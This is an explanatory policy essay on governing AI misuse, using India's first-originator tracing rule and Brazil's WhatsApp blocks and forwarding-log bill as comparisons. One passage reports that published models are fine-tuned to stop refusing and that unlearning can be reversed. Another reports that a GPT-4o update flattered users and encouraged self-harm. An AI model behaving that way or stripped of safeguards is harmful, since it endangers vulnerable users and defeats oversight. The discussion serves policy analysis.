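# Governing AI misuse where no platform controls the tool: lessons from message tracing in India and Brazil

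## Who can intervene when messages are encrypted or models run locally

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by producing sexual abuse images or writing malicious software. Most efforts to prevent it rely on the company that operates the system, which can refuse or record requests it processes on its own computers. But some developers publish models that anyone can download and run on a private computer, where no company sees the requests. Governments faced a similar problem earlier, when messaging services adopted encryption that prevented even the services from reading messages. India and Brazil both tried to make the services identify who had started a message, and the results are relevant to what governments can expect to achieve with AI models.

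In May 2023, a forged resignation letter attributed to Manik Saha, chief minister of the Indian state of Tripura, spread on social media. Police traced a Facebook post of the letter to a screenshot from a WhatsApp group. On 27 May, two days after police opened a case, a magistrate ordered WhatsApp to name the letter's "first originator", the term in India's rules for the first person to send a given message on a service. WhatsApp said its encryption made this impossible, according to India Today NE's *Tripura high court grants interim relief to WhatsApp* (2023), and in September it went to the state's High Court. The judges suspended the order because the magistrate had not specifically examined how far the letter threatened public order.

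The other case began in October 2023, when Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, told the US clearing house for child-abuse reports that an Instagram user had apparently sent computer-generated sexual images of children to a minor. Investigators linked the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home and laptop. Prosecutors allege that he installed Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, on the laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and produced hundreds of images. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld, on free-speech grounds, the dismissal of the charge of possessing the images at home (*United States v. Steven Anderegg*, LAW.co, 2026). The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor remain.

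In Tripura, the police knew which company had carried the letter, but the company could not identify who sent it first. In Wisconsin, no company took part in making the images, and the police found the laptop only because its owner had sent some of them through Instagram.

### What an encrypted service still knows

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text before sending it, the service passes along the scrambled version, and only the receiver's phone has the key to unscramble it. WhatsApp's servers delete a message once it is delivered and keep an undelivered one for up to 30 days in a form the company cannot read, according to the privacy policy that took effect on 2 July (WhatsApp, 2026).

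When messages are encrypted, WhatsApp still has metadata, meaning data about a message other than its content. It knows the phone number behind every account, the type of phone, the internet address from which it connects and the times of activity. It can also read profile pictures and the names and descriptions of groups. Since July 2026, users have been able to hide their number from new contacts behind a username (MacRumors, *WhatsApp Begins Rolling Out New Username Feature*, 2026). But opening an account still requires a phone number (The Next Web, 2026), so WhatsApp can link the username to the number.

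Police can obtain much of this information. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist reviewed the large services' practices for Canada's intelligence oversight committee. His *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations* (2024) explains that once WhatsApp approves a legal request about a user, it records whom that user contacts, when, and from which internet address. In the United States, WhatsApp delivers such records every 15 minutes, according to an FBI document that The Jerusalem Post covered in *Authorities can track your live WhatsApp info, FBI document says*.

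These records begin on the date of the request, but a court trying to find out who started a rumour needs to know about messages delivered days or weeks earlier. WhatsApp tells police in its *Guide for Law Enforcement* that it ordinarily keeps neither delivered messages nor transaction logs of them. Even a complete log of who wrote to whom would not be enough, because the server cannot tell when two encrypted messages contain the same text. The sender's phone marks a forwarded message as forwarded, but the mark is not visible to WhatsApp's server, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, explains. So to trace one message on request, a service would have to trace every message in advance. This is the main objection the Indian digital-rights group SFLC.in raises in *Tripura's Traceability Trials and Tribulations*, and nothing in WhatsApp's present design resolves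 it.

Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain* shows that Signal keeps very little metadata, while other services hold subscriber records and more. Metadata can compromise privacy even without the text of the messages. An internal WhatsApp memo, discussed in TechRadar's *WhatsApp encryption isn't the problem, metadata is*, warned that an observer who collected and correlated traffic could defeat the app's privacy design even if the encryption held. Police who seize an unlocked phone can also read its messages as the owner would, despite the encryption.

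### Hosted, open-weight and on-device models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behaviour. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests over the internet, so the provider can log or refuse a request or close the user's account. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and change it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer this term to "open source" in *Beyond the Binary* because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer, whether or not its weights are public.

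These terms overlap, since "open-weight" describes who can obtain the weights and "on-device" describes where the computing happens. A company can run an open-weight model on its servers and log every request, as it would with a secret model. A model on a phone can also remain under a company's control. Apple supplies a language model with the iPhone's operating system and writes the interface that other apps use to reach it. Apple can therefore filter requests, or replace the model in a system update, without learning what any particular person typed. Stable Diffusion on Anderegg's laptop was also an on-device model, but he had installed it himself and no company controlled his use of it.

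A company that hosts an AI model may also be unable to read users' conversations with it. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which runs on servers inside sealed areas of the processor so that even Meta cannot read the chats, according to PPC Land's *WhatsApp drops phone number requirement for new contacts with username feature*. The provider of such a service still chooses which model it runs and can shut the service down.

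Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to adapt models to neglected languages or specialised professions, but it can also remove safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of published text models have been fine-tuned specifically to stop refusing requests, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have tried to train dangerous knowledge out of models before release, a method called unlearning, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Filters outside the model are weaker still, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

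Not every offender can run every model. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. An image generator that can run on a laptop does not have this barrier.

### The stages at which someone could act

A chokepoint is a company or other party that harmful activity must pass through and that can stop or record it. WhatsApp was not a chokepoint for the content of the Tripura letter, because it could carry the letter on its servers without recognising it. Instagram was a chokepoint for Anderegg's images, because Meta could examine what he had sent and report it. The table shows who has this power at each stage, from the making of a tool to the harm.

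| Stage | Encrypted messages | AI models that users run themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | The messaging company designs the app and its encryption | The developer chooses the training data and the safeguards |
| Releasing it | The company issues every version of the official app | The developer decides whether to publish the weights, and cannot take them back |
| Hosting it | App stores and internet providers can cut off access to the app | Model-hosting sites can delete a model, though not the copies that people already hold |
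| Running it | The company can suspend accounts and change features | The user alone, unless the model comes with the operating system |
| Sending the result | The company sees accounts and times but no content | Any platform that carries the file and can read it |
| Reaching the victim | The recipient can report the message; police can search phones | The recipient can report the file; police can search computers |

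Regulators have begun at the building stage, but mostly with rules for very large models. The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law require developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations respectively, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). An image generator that runs on a laptop falls far below both thresholds. At release, developers can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences do much, since Meta's licence prohibited military use and Chinese military researchers allegedly used its model anyway. The remaining point of intervention is the decision to publish, which became a political dispute in 2026 for the most powerful models.

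Model-hosting sites, where people download models and add-ons made by others, have more power to intervene. Hugging Face, the largest, carries more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), and can remove any of them. For messaging, the nearest equivalents are app stores and internet providers. India used both in June 2026, when an official order had them block Telegram until 22 June. The same order required Telegram to switch off message editing until the end of the month, according to *Don't Shoot the Messenger*, an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Telegram challenged the order in the Delhi High Court, but the government at least had a company to address that could change the feature.

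When somebody runs a model at home, there is no operator who can intervene, as there is with a hosted tool. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Springfield Man* (2026) describes a prosecution that ended in June 2026, in which the defendant had used an image-generation website to depict celebrities as abused minors. The website's operator could have refused the requests or kept a record of them.

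Files made at home usually have to be sent before they reach a victim, and encryption can then hide them from the service carrying them. A service that can read an image can report it, as happened with Anderegg's. If someone makes an image on a laptop and sends it over WhatsApp, there may be no opportunity to intervene until a recipient reports it. WhatsApp receives the images that users report, so a report gives it evidence it could not have found itself. But by then the recipient has already seen the image, and a willing recipient will not report it.

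### An operator for the app, none for the model

Encryption prevents a messaging company from reading messages, but the company still controls the app. It can change the app for everyone in the next update, and it can lose its market if it defies a court. When a model's weights are published, the original publisher is known, but no central operator controls the copies people run.

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI hosts, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. As Casper and colleagues observe, it could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Once a model is public, its publisher cannot make it secret again, and a corrected version works only where users choose to install it.

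Messaging operators also have limited control. Systems such as email have no single operator who could track forwarding. Where an operator does exist, EFF warns that a phone running an unofficial version of the app can delete the sender's details from a forwarded message or insert somebody else's. A tracing rule therefore pushes companies to suppress every version of the app except their own. The equivalent for a published model would be controlling which software people may run on their computers.

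### How to judge a rule

Three measures apply to each of the rules and cases that follow. Enforceability depends on whether some party can do what the rule demands, whether the government can reach that party, and how easily users can avoid the rule. Much of the avoidance is displacement, in which users move to another app, model or country. Moving is easy. *WhatsApp Uses Status Updates to Remind Users About Its Privacy Commitments* (MacRumors, 2021) reports that millions of people left WhatsApp for rivals such as Telegram and Signal in early 2021 after a notice about sharing data with Facebook, although WhatsApp insisted that the change did not affect private chats. Users can also avoid a rule without leaving an app. EFF points out that they can copy and paste a message instead of forwarding it, which restarts the chain, or register with a foreign number. People who have already downloaded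 a model don't need to do even that, because their copy keeps working if the law changes.

How much a rule harms privacy depends mostly on whose data it collects before anyone is suspected. An order to record one suspect's contacts affects the suspect and the people who write to them, while a rule that every forwarded message must leave a trace, as in Brazil's plan to log mass-forwarded messages, affects people nobody suspects. EFF cites a test from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who compared such surveillance to searching for needles in a haystack. Under that test, even when officials are looking for particular needles, they must weigh the search's effect on the haystack, meaning everyone whose data is collected, against the harm they hope to prevent. By this standard, a rule can harm privacy even if officials never open the records, because the company must still create them.

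An outcome is a measurable change, such as suspects identified, convictions won or a fall in harmful material. Companies and governments more often publish counts of activity, which are easier to collect and can mislead. Canadian authorities sent WhatsApp 1,149 legal requests and 1,710 emergency requests in the first half of 2022, and Geist reports that 83.7 per cent of requests produced some data. That rate measures cooperation but does not show how many investigations the data advanced. The result in Tripura is clearer. By October 2023, more than four months after the magistrate's order, WhatsApp had named nobody and the High Court had put the order on hold.

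## India's rule on naming the first sender of a message

The Tripura magistrate relied on Rule 4(2) of India's Information Technology Rules, which the government issued in February 2021. The demand behind the rule goes back to 2018, when crowds in several parts of India killed strangers they took for child kidnappers. The Daily Dot's *WhatsApp's 100 billion daily messages in India* (2023) describes how a mob in Bengaluru lynched a young labourer because people thought he was luring children with sweets, and how a crowd in Maharashtra beat and stoned five members of a tribal community to death. WhatsApp messages had warned of a gang that murdered children and harvested their organs. The article says fake news has allegedly led to more than 40 deaths in India.

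In July 2018 the responsible minister promised Parliament a stronger legal framework for social media, and in December the government published draft rules, which drew 171 comments. *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules*, a government note from the Embassy of India, Cairo, gives this chronology and a second motive for the rule. In February 2020 an upper house committee that had studied pornography on social media and its effect on children recommended that services be able to identify the first originator of such material.

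Tracing the first sender is more useful against child abuse material than against rumours that lead to killings. Sending child abuse material is a crime whatever the sender intended, so the first sender is an offender. Someone who starts a rumour about kidnappers may believe it, and those who kill because of it are other people, whom police can look for at the scene.

The courts were considering tracing at the same time. In 2019, in a case brought by Antony Clement Rubin, the Madras High Court asked a computer scientist, V. Kamakoti, whether WhatsApp could trace messages without breaking its encryption, and he proposed attaching the originator's details to each message. The Supreme Court took over the case in October 2019, according to the exam-coaching site Olive Greens. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, quotes the Supreme Court judges as unsure how companies based abroad, without even a grievance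 officer in India, "would be compelled to reveal this information". The 2021 rules addressed this by requiring each large platform to appoint a compliance officer, a police contact and a grievance officer who all live in India.

### What Rule 4(2) requires

Rule 4(2) covers services that mainly carry messages and have more than five million registered users in India. WhatsApp, with more than 500 million, is the largest. The Internet Society (2024), a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, also lists Signal and Apple's iMessage. A service that can read its users' messages could comply by searching its own servers, so the rule is hardest to follow for services that use end-to-end encryption.

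Courts and the officials who approve interception under Section 69 of the Information Technology Act can order a service to identify the first originator of a message. The officials do not need a judge's consent. Any order must come with an electronic copy of the message.

The order must also concern an offence on a fixed list. The list covers offences relating to India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states and public order, along with incitement to any of these. It also covers rape and offences involving sexually explicit images or the sexual abuse of children. Defamation and forgery are not on the list. The rule refers to a prison term of at least five years, but it is unclear whether this minimum applies to the whole list or only to the sexual offences.

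Nobody may issue an order if a less intrusive method would identify the originator. A service that complies with an order does not have to disclose the contents of any message, any further information about the originator, or anything about its other users. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) that it wants only the account's registration details, but the document has no legal force.

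If the first sender is outside India, the rule treats the first person who sent the message inside India as its first originator. When a rumour arrives from abroad, the police may therefore get the name of someone who only passed it on. The same can happen with a message that begins in India. Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *WhatsApp Challenges IT Rules 2021 on Traceability Clause*, a law firm's summary of the dispute, notes that the Act defines an originator as anyone who sends, generates, stores or transmits a message. Someone who copies a text from a website into a chat could be its first originator on WhatsApp without having written any of it.

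A company that disobeys loses its "safe harbour", the protection under Section 79 of the Act against liability for what its users send. WhatsApp could then face claims and prosecutions over its users' messages. It has asked the Delhi High Court to rule out criminal liability for any failure to comply.

### The government's case

The government argues mainly that the rule affects very few people. When WhatsApp went to court in May 2021, the ministry replied that police could trace an originator only after other remedies had failed, which made tracing "a last resort measure". GALA's *An Update on India's Information Technology*, a briefing by a network of advertising lawyers, reproduces the statement. Each request needs its own order and must concern an offence on the list. The police already have the message, so they learn from the company only which account sent it first.

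The government argues that the right to privacy has limits, and that courts must weigh it against the rights of people who are, or could become, victims of crimes committed through these services. At a hearing in April 2024, its lawyer gave communal violence as an example of when tracing matters, as reported in Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The government also argues that WhatsApp is poorly placed to object to a narrower use of personal data by the police, because it collects such data and shares it with its parent company for commercial purposes.

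MeitY says it does not want to weaken encryption and suggests that services could compare hashes, which are short codes computed from messages. Identical messages produce identical hashes, so a service could match the hash of the message the police have against hashes it had stored earlier, without reading any messages. The ministry leaves the method to the companies. The government told the court that if a company cannot trace a message without breaking encryption, it "ought to develop such mechanism" as a public duty.

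The same document also argues, more doubtfully, that a company which forbids unlawful content in its terms of use should be able to detect it, because otherwise it cannot enforce those terms. But a landlord can forbid drug dealing without putting cameras in the flats, and WhatsApp can likewise enforce its terms by acting on reports from recipients and closing accounts, even though it cannot see every breach.

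### WhatsApp's case and the Puttaswamy test

In the passages of its petition quoted by LiveLaw, WhatsApp argues that it could trace a message on request only if it made every message traceable in advance. At the April 2024 hearing, its lawyer, Tejas Karia, said WhatsApp would have to keep the complete chain of each message and store "millions and millions of messages" for years.

The government's suggestion supports WhatsApp on this point, because a hash comparison works only if the service stored the hash and the account that sent it before the police asked. Officials may look at the records case by case, but the company has to collect them from everyone beforehand. Telephone companies also log calls before anyone is under suspicion, and the government could fairly ask why messages should be different. One difference is that a call log shows that two people spoke, whereas a tracing record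 would let someone who has the text of a message find out who sent it.

Whether that difference makes the rule unconstitutional depends largely on a 2017 judgment of India's Supreme Court, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The state can restrict it only if the restriction passes a three-part test. A valid law must authorise the restriction (legality), the restriction must serve a legitimate aim of the state, with guarantees against arbitrary use (necessity), and it must go no further than that aim requires (proportionality). WhatsApp argues that Rule 4(2) fails each part.

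The legal difficulty is that Parliament never voted for tracing. The ministry imposed the requirement through rules made under an Act. WhatsApp reads that Act as letting the ministry define the ordinary care companies must take, but not order them to rebuild their services. Grover, Rajwade and Katira (2021), in a law review article, also conclude that traceability goes beyond the ministry's rule-making power under the Act. The government relies on Section 87, which lets it make rules for carrying out the Act. It can also cite a Supreme Court order of December 2018, which said that it may frame guidelines to eliminate child pornography and videos of rape. However, that order dealt with removing such material from platforms, and finding the first sender requires a different kind of system.

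The necessity argument depends on who checks an order. WhatsApp objects that executive officials can issue one without a judge. The rule forbids orders where less intrusive means would work, but the official who wants the name also decides whether they would. *Decrypting Rule 4(2)*, a post on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, predicted that courts would defer to the government once it invoked law and order or national security. So far the High Courts have not done so. In Tripura, the judges suspended the magistrate's order because there was no finding on public order. These rulings are interim, though, and concerned a magistrate's order, not one issued secretly by officials.

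WhatsApp argues that the rule is disproportionate because it would have to make hundreds of millions of people's messages traceable when police might want to trace only a handful of people. It adds that people will speak less freely, even when what they say is lawful, if they know that a service can identify them. The government's best answer is that the records do no harm unless someone opens them, but this assumes that every official with access can be trusted and that no outsider ever steals the records.

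An expert consensus that tracing requires breaking encryption would help WhatsApp, but whether one exists is disputed. Bhatt & Joshi Associates cite a parliamentary committee's report that technology experts unanimously considered tracing impossible without breaking encryption. Kamakoti had told the Madras court otherwise, so the experts were not unanimous. They disagree partly about what "breaking encryption" means, because a service could keep a message's text encrypted and still destroy the anonymity that users expect from encryption.

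The government also tried to keep WhatsApp's free-speech argument out of court. It argued in an affidavit that the right to free speech belongs to Indian citizens, so a foreign company could not rely on it. The government made a similar objection when X, formerly Twitter, challenged orders to block accounts. According to The Legal 500, a directory of law firms, the Karnataka High Court allowed X to bring its petition. The court then ruled against X and ordered it to pay 5 million rupees in costs, partly because it had ignored the blocking orders for more than a year.

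### More than five years without a ruling

WhatsApp filed its petition in the last days of May 2021, as the deadline for compliance ran out. BloombergQuint's *WhatsApp's Case Against The Indian Government* gives its length as 224 pages. Facebook filed a separate petition. In May 2022 the Supreme Court halted High Court proceedings on the rules. On 22 March 2024 it transferred the challenges pending in the Karnataka, Madras, Calcutta, Kerala and Bombay courts to the Delhi High Court, so that one court could hear them all.

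The hearing on 25 April 2024 drew the most attention. "If we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes," Karia told the judges, according to Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption*. India is WhatsApp's largest market, so leaving would be expensive, and the statement was partly a bargaining position. But the threat also had a practical basis, because a version of WhatsApp that recorded the source of every Indian message would affect people abroad who write to Indians. The judges took neither side, saying that privacy was not absolute and that "somewhere balance has to be done". When they asked whether any other country had such a rule, Karia said that none did, "not even in Brazil".

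The judges then adjourned until August. By November they had 21 cases to hear together, according to the Delhi High Court's order in *Foundation for Independent Journalism & Ors. versus Union of India*. The petitioners include WhatsApp, news publishers, broadcasters, the singer T.M. Krishna, the actor Amol Palekar and SFLC.in, which had filed a petition in Kerala in 2021 asking for recognition of a right to encrypt. Many of the others are concerned with different parts of the rules, such as the code for online news, and combining the cases may have lengthened the delay in deciding WhatsApp's question about encryption. The court set the next hearing for January 2025.

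*Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in August 2026. The same court moved much faster on Telegram's challenge to a June 2026 blocking order, which it dismissed on 19 June, according to *From Post To Platform* (Singh, 2026). Blocking an app also raises hard legal questions, but internet providers can carry out a block at once, whereas a ruling for the government on Rule 4(2) would require WhatsApp to build something it says it will not build.

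In November 2026, the Supreme Court again asked WhatsApp, along with similar services, to set out the steps they propose against cybercrime and "digital arrest" scams, according to the news site LiveLaw (Anjum, 2026, *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures*). In these scams, fraudsters pretend to be police officers and demand money. The steps need not involve tracing, and the government has already pursued measures that don't, such as tying accounts to a SIM card.

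### Why Indian lawyers cite a case about Russia

Naregal's article looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered Telegram to hand over encryption keys and other information that would let it decode the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its optional end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, and others challenged the order in the Russian courts and lost. Podchasov then took the case to the European Court.

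The European judges found that Russia had violated the right to private life and correspondence. They objected to laws that made services store all users' communications and gave the security services access without adequate safeguards. They also reasoned that requiring a provider to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages could force it to weaken its system for all users, which was disproportionate to the aim of catching a few. WhatsApp similarly argues that a demand aimed at a few suspects can still require a change that affects everyone.

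The judgment does not bind Indian courts, since India is not a party to the European Convention. Indian lawyers can use it as persuasive authority because the Puttaswamy test involves a similar question about proportionality. The government can argue that the cases differ because the FSB wanted to read messages, whereas Rule 4(2) requires services to identify a sender and excludes content. If a court accepts that a service can record senders without weakening its encryption, the European reasoning about decryption will not settle the matter. The passages on storing everyone's data would then be more useful to WhatsApp, because tracing also requires records about people whom nobody suspects.

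### What tracing could have added in Tripura

The police needed little from WhatsApp at the start of the Tripura case. The post appeared on 25 May 2023 on the Facebook page of a Tipra Motha party candidate who had lost in that year's state election. It showed a resignation letter dated 22 May, with a comment suggesting that another change might be coming. The candidate said that she did not run the page herself and that a member of her IT team had shared the post. The investigating officer had established that the screenshot in the post came from a WhatsApp group called "Aamader Mukkhomontri", Bengali for "Our Chief Minister".

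Members of the ruling party, the BJP, complained to the police the same day, but someone had already removed the post. Northeast Rising, a regional news site, reports that the police opened the case against unknown persons. The charges included forgery, defamation, conspiracy, personation and insult intended to provoke a breach of the peace. Only the last comes close to a public order offence, and none is a national security offence or a sexual crime.

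Two days later the magistrate ordered WhatsApp to name the first originator. Experts quoted in *WhatsApp traceability under IT Rules, 2021 faces Tripura test* (Agrawal, 2023) believed that no Indian police force had used the rule against WhatsApp before. An obvious alternative was to question the person who had posted the screenshot, check that person's phone to see which member had put the letter in the group, and work backwards from that member to whoever had supplied it. Karia later told the Delhi judges that investigators could trace an originator "traditionally" in this way, by following the sequence of senders.

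Police who follow the chain may find that someone has deleted the message or refuses to talk, and a letter that passed through fifty groups would leave them with fifty phones to find. A tracing system would go straight to the first account, an advantage that grows with the number of times people forward a message. In Tripura, however, the police had not shown that the slower method had failed, and two days was hardly enough time to try it.

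Even a working system might have identified the wrong person, because the first account to send the letter on WhatsApp need not belong to the forger, who could have made it on a computer and passed it on by email or on paper. The hash method that MeitY proposed also would not have worked from a screenshot, which is a new file with a different hash from the image in the WhatsApp group. To get a match, the police would have needed the original file from the phone of someone who had received it, and that phone would also show who had sent it.

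WhatsApp resisted the order for months before it petitioned the Tripura High Court on 22 September. Its lawyer, Mukul Rohatgi, argued that neither the police application nor the magistrate's order identified any threat to public order. The state's Advocate General replied that WhatsApp had no right to object on behalf of its users, and that none of the accused had come to court to complain. But the police had opened the case against unknown persons, and an anonymous sender could hardly contest the order in court without revealing who he was. If WhatsApp could not object, nobody could challenge the order before it took effect.

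The judges suspended the order within a week but let the police keep investigating the forged letter by other means, as The Walkers' *The Tripura High Court has issued a stay order* (2023) reports. On 13 May 2024 the court sent the file to Delhi at WhatsApp's request, and the state did not oppose the move, according to Tripura High Court's *Whatsapp Llc vs Union Of India* (2024). The Tripura judges therefore never decided whether the magistrate had acted lawfully. Neither the 2024 order nor the press coverage of the stay names a forger.

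### No known disclosure

Authorities have tried to learn a sender's identity from WhatsApp in at least two other disputes. In late 2023 the central government wanted WhatsApp to trace the people behind deepfake videos of politicians that were circulating before a national election. The IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the traceability provision was needed "to create some accountability". The Daily Dot reported in November 2023 that WhatsApp had refused both this request and the one from Tripura. WhatsApp continued to operate in India. Tracing would have identified whoever first sent a video on WhatsApp, who may not have made it. India's 2026 rules on AI-made content are based on labels instead.

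The other dispute involved obscene videos of a private individual, a woman from the town of Kilimanoor in Kerala. Police asked WhatsApp for the phone number and internet address of the account that the videos came from. WhatsApp refused, citing its privacy policy, and a magistrate summoned one of its Indian executives to appear in person. On 20 February 2024, a day before he was due in court, the Kerala High Court suspended the summons because the offence carried a sentence of less than five years, according to Inc42's *Kerala HC Stays Summons Issued To WhatsApp India Executive*.

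This case challenges WhatsApp's position more than the Tripura case does. The woman had suffered the kind of harm the government cites to defend the rule, and the judges suspended the summons because the offence carried too short a sentence, without settling the privacy argument. The five-year minimum protects people from being traced over trivial offences, but it also excludes some victims of serious abuse. The government could amend the list of offences, but WhatsApp would still say that it does not know who sent the message first.

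No public record shows that any service has ever identified a first originator under Rule 4(2). It may have happened without the public knowing, because officials can issue orders under Section 69 without a public hearing, and a service that can read its users' messages could have complied quietly. A secret disclosure by WhatsApp is unlikely, because it has told the Delhi High Court that it would first have to build a system to record every message, and has said that it would rather leave India. The government might argue that the rule deters people from starting rumours even if police never obtain a name, but that depends on people expecting to be caught, and anyone in India who has followed the dispute knows that WhatsApp has refused to identify first originators.

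## Brazil's plan to log mass-forwarded messages

WhatsApp's lawyer correctly told the Delhi judges that no other country had a rule like India's, "not even in Brazil", but Brazil had come close. In June 2020 its Senate voted to make messaging services log the people who helped a message spread widely. The lower house's version of the bill dropped the requirement in 2021. Before the bill, Brazilian judges had tried to force WhatsApp to hand over messages by blocking it nationwide.

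### The blocks of 2015 and 2016

In December 2015 a court in the state of São Paulo ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp for 48 hours because WhatsApp had not supplied data for a criminal investigation. An appeal judge lifted the block after about 12 hours. On 2 May 2016 Marcel Maia Montalvão, a judge in the town of Lagarto in the state of Sergipe, ordered a 72-hour nationwide block. Edson Fachin, a justice of the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's highest court, later quoted Montalvão's order at length in his vote in *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 403 Sergipe*.

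The federal police were investigating a drug-trafficking ring and wanted the suspects' messages decrypted and in real time. Montalvão had already ordered the arrest of Facebook's vice-president for Latin America. He admitted that blocking WhatsApp might seem self-defeating, since suspects who could not use it would send no messages for the police to read. He ordered the block anyway to make the company obey.

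The police did not believe that WhatsApp was unable to help. They argued that a company must understand a system it built well enough to open it, and that WhatsApp Web, which shows a user's chats on a computer, proved that chats could be copied. But WhatsApp Web works because the user links the computer to the account, and it does not give the company a key to the chats.

The state court in Sergipe suspended Montalvão's order. On 19 July 2016 another judge, Daniela Barbosa Assumpção de Souza of Duque de Caxias, near Rio de Janeiro, ordered WhatsApp blocked until Facebook complied. Ricardo Lewandowski, then president of the Supreme Federal Court, lifted the block the same day. In his order, which the court's case summary reproduces, he called a nationwide block disproportionate and noted that courts themselves used WhatsApp to notify people of rulings. He did not decide whether the company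 had to reveal messages, because he considered the question too technical for an urgent decision.

The blocks pressured WhatsApp to do something it said it could not do, and its users lost service. In a later case, Justice Alexandre de Moraes had internet providers block X on 30 August 2024 after its owner, Elon Musk, refused to appoint a legal representative in Brazil. Moraes restored access on 8 October, after X complied with the court's orders. X had objected to those orders, but it was technically able to carry them out.

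### Weber, Fachin and encryption that a company cannot undo

The Popular Socialist Party, now called Cidadania, went to the Supreme Federal Court after the Lagarto block. Its case, ADPF 403, challenges the judges' orders to block WhatsApp through a procedure for contesting official acts that violate basic constitutional rights. A separate case, ADI 5527, challenges provisions of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. Judges had based their blocks on Article 12 of that law, which includes suspension among its penalties. The two justices in charge of the cases, Rosa Weber and Fachin, voted in May 2020.

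Weber rejected any reading of the law that would punish a provider for failing to hand over messages it could obtain only by "deliberately weakening privacy protection mechanisms" built into its app (EFF's translation). Fachin went further and voted to bar judges from issuing any order that demands access to end-to-end encrypted messages or weakens an app's encryption by other means. He reasoned that providers could not be punished for disobeying an order that was invalid.

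Fachin accepted that encryption makes some investigations harder. At a public hearing, prosecutors had named child pornography, organised crime, and drug and arms trafficking as the crimes for which they most needed interception. He concluded, however, that the gains from special access would not justify its risks. Criminals could also exploit a weakness made for the police, and suspects could move to another app, leaving ordinary users with the weaker one. He cited a report by the American researchers James Lewis, Denise Zheng and William Carter, which found that encryption affected few cases. That is his weakest evidence, because the number of affected cases can grow as more people use encrypted apps. Fachin allowed for this, writing that new evidence might one day show that interception was indispensable.

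He would still require companies to obey proportionate orders for data they can supply without breaking encryption. Both justices would allow an app to be suspended only if it has violated its users' privacy, and Fachin would leave that decision to the national data protection authority.

Neither Weber's nor Fachin's conclusion settles whether Brazil could require tracing. A log of who forwarded what leaves the text of messages encrypted, so Weber's rule on handing over content would not clearly cover it. Fachin's wording might cover it if a court decided that recording forwards weakens encryption. Moraes interrupted the 2020 vote by asking for more time to study the case. The court returned to it in April 2024, but no final ruling is known. Lewandowski's 2016 order was only an interim measure against one block.

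### From the 2018 election to Bill 2630

Shortly before the second round of the 2018 presidential election, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that businesses had paid for bulk WhatsApp messages attacking the Workers' Party. The party's candidate, Fernando Haddad, lost to Jair Bolsonaro, who denied any part in the scheme. In 2019 a WhatsApp manager acknowledged that companies had sent messages in bulk during the campaign.

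Bulk senders need telephone numbers as well as software. *Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais* (Aguiar, Bioni and colleagues, 2021), a technical note from the research group Data Privacy Brasil, describes "digital strategy" firms that obtain databases covering millions of people, such as a phone company's customers, and automatically send them messages. The recipients may then forward the messages to friends and relatives, who cannot tell that a firm started them.

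Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced Bill 2630, known as the "fake news bill", on 13 May 2020, and the Senate passed it on 30 June by 44 votes to 32. The Marco Civil had grown out of wide public consultation, and EFF criticised the Senate for rushing the new bill through without such consultation.

### What Article 10 demanded

Article 10 of the bill required messaging services with more than two million users in Brazil to keep records of mass-forwarded messages. A message counted as mass-forwarded if more than five users sent it, within a period of up to 15 days, to groups, broadcast lists or similar features that reach several people at once. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, reproduces the text.

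For each such message, the service had to record which users had forwarded it in this way, the date and time of each forward, and the total number of people who received it. It had to keep these records for three months. If a message reached fewer than 1,000 people, the service had to destroy its records of that message.

A popular joke could pass these thresholds in an afternoon. If six people each post it to a different group of 170 members, and the groups have no members in common, 1,014 other people receive it. Article 10 would then require a record of all six senders, although each sent it only once and they may never have met.

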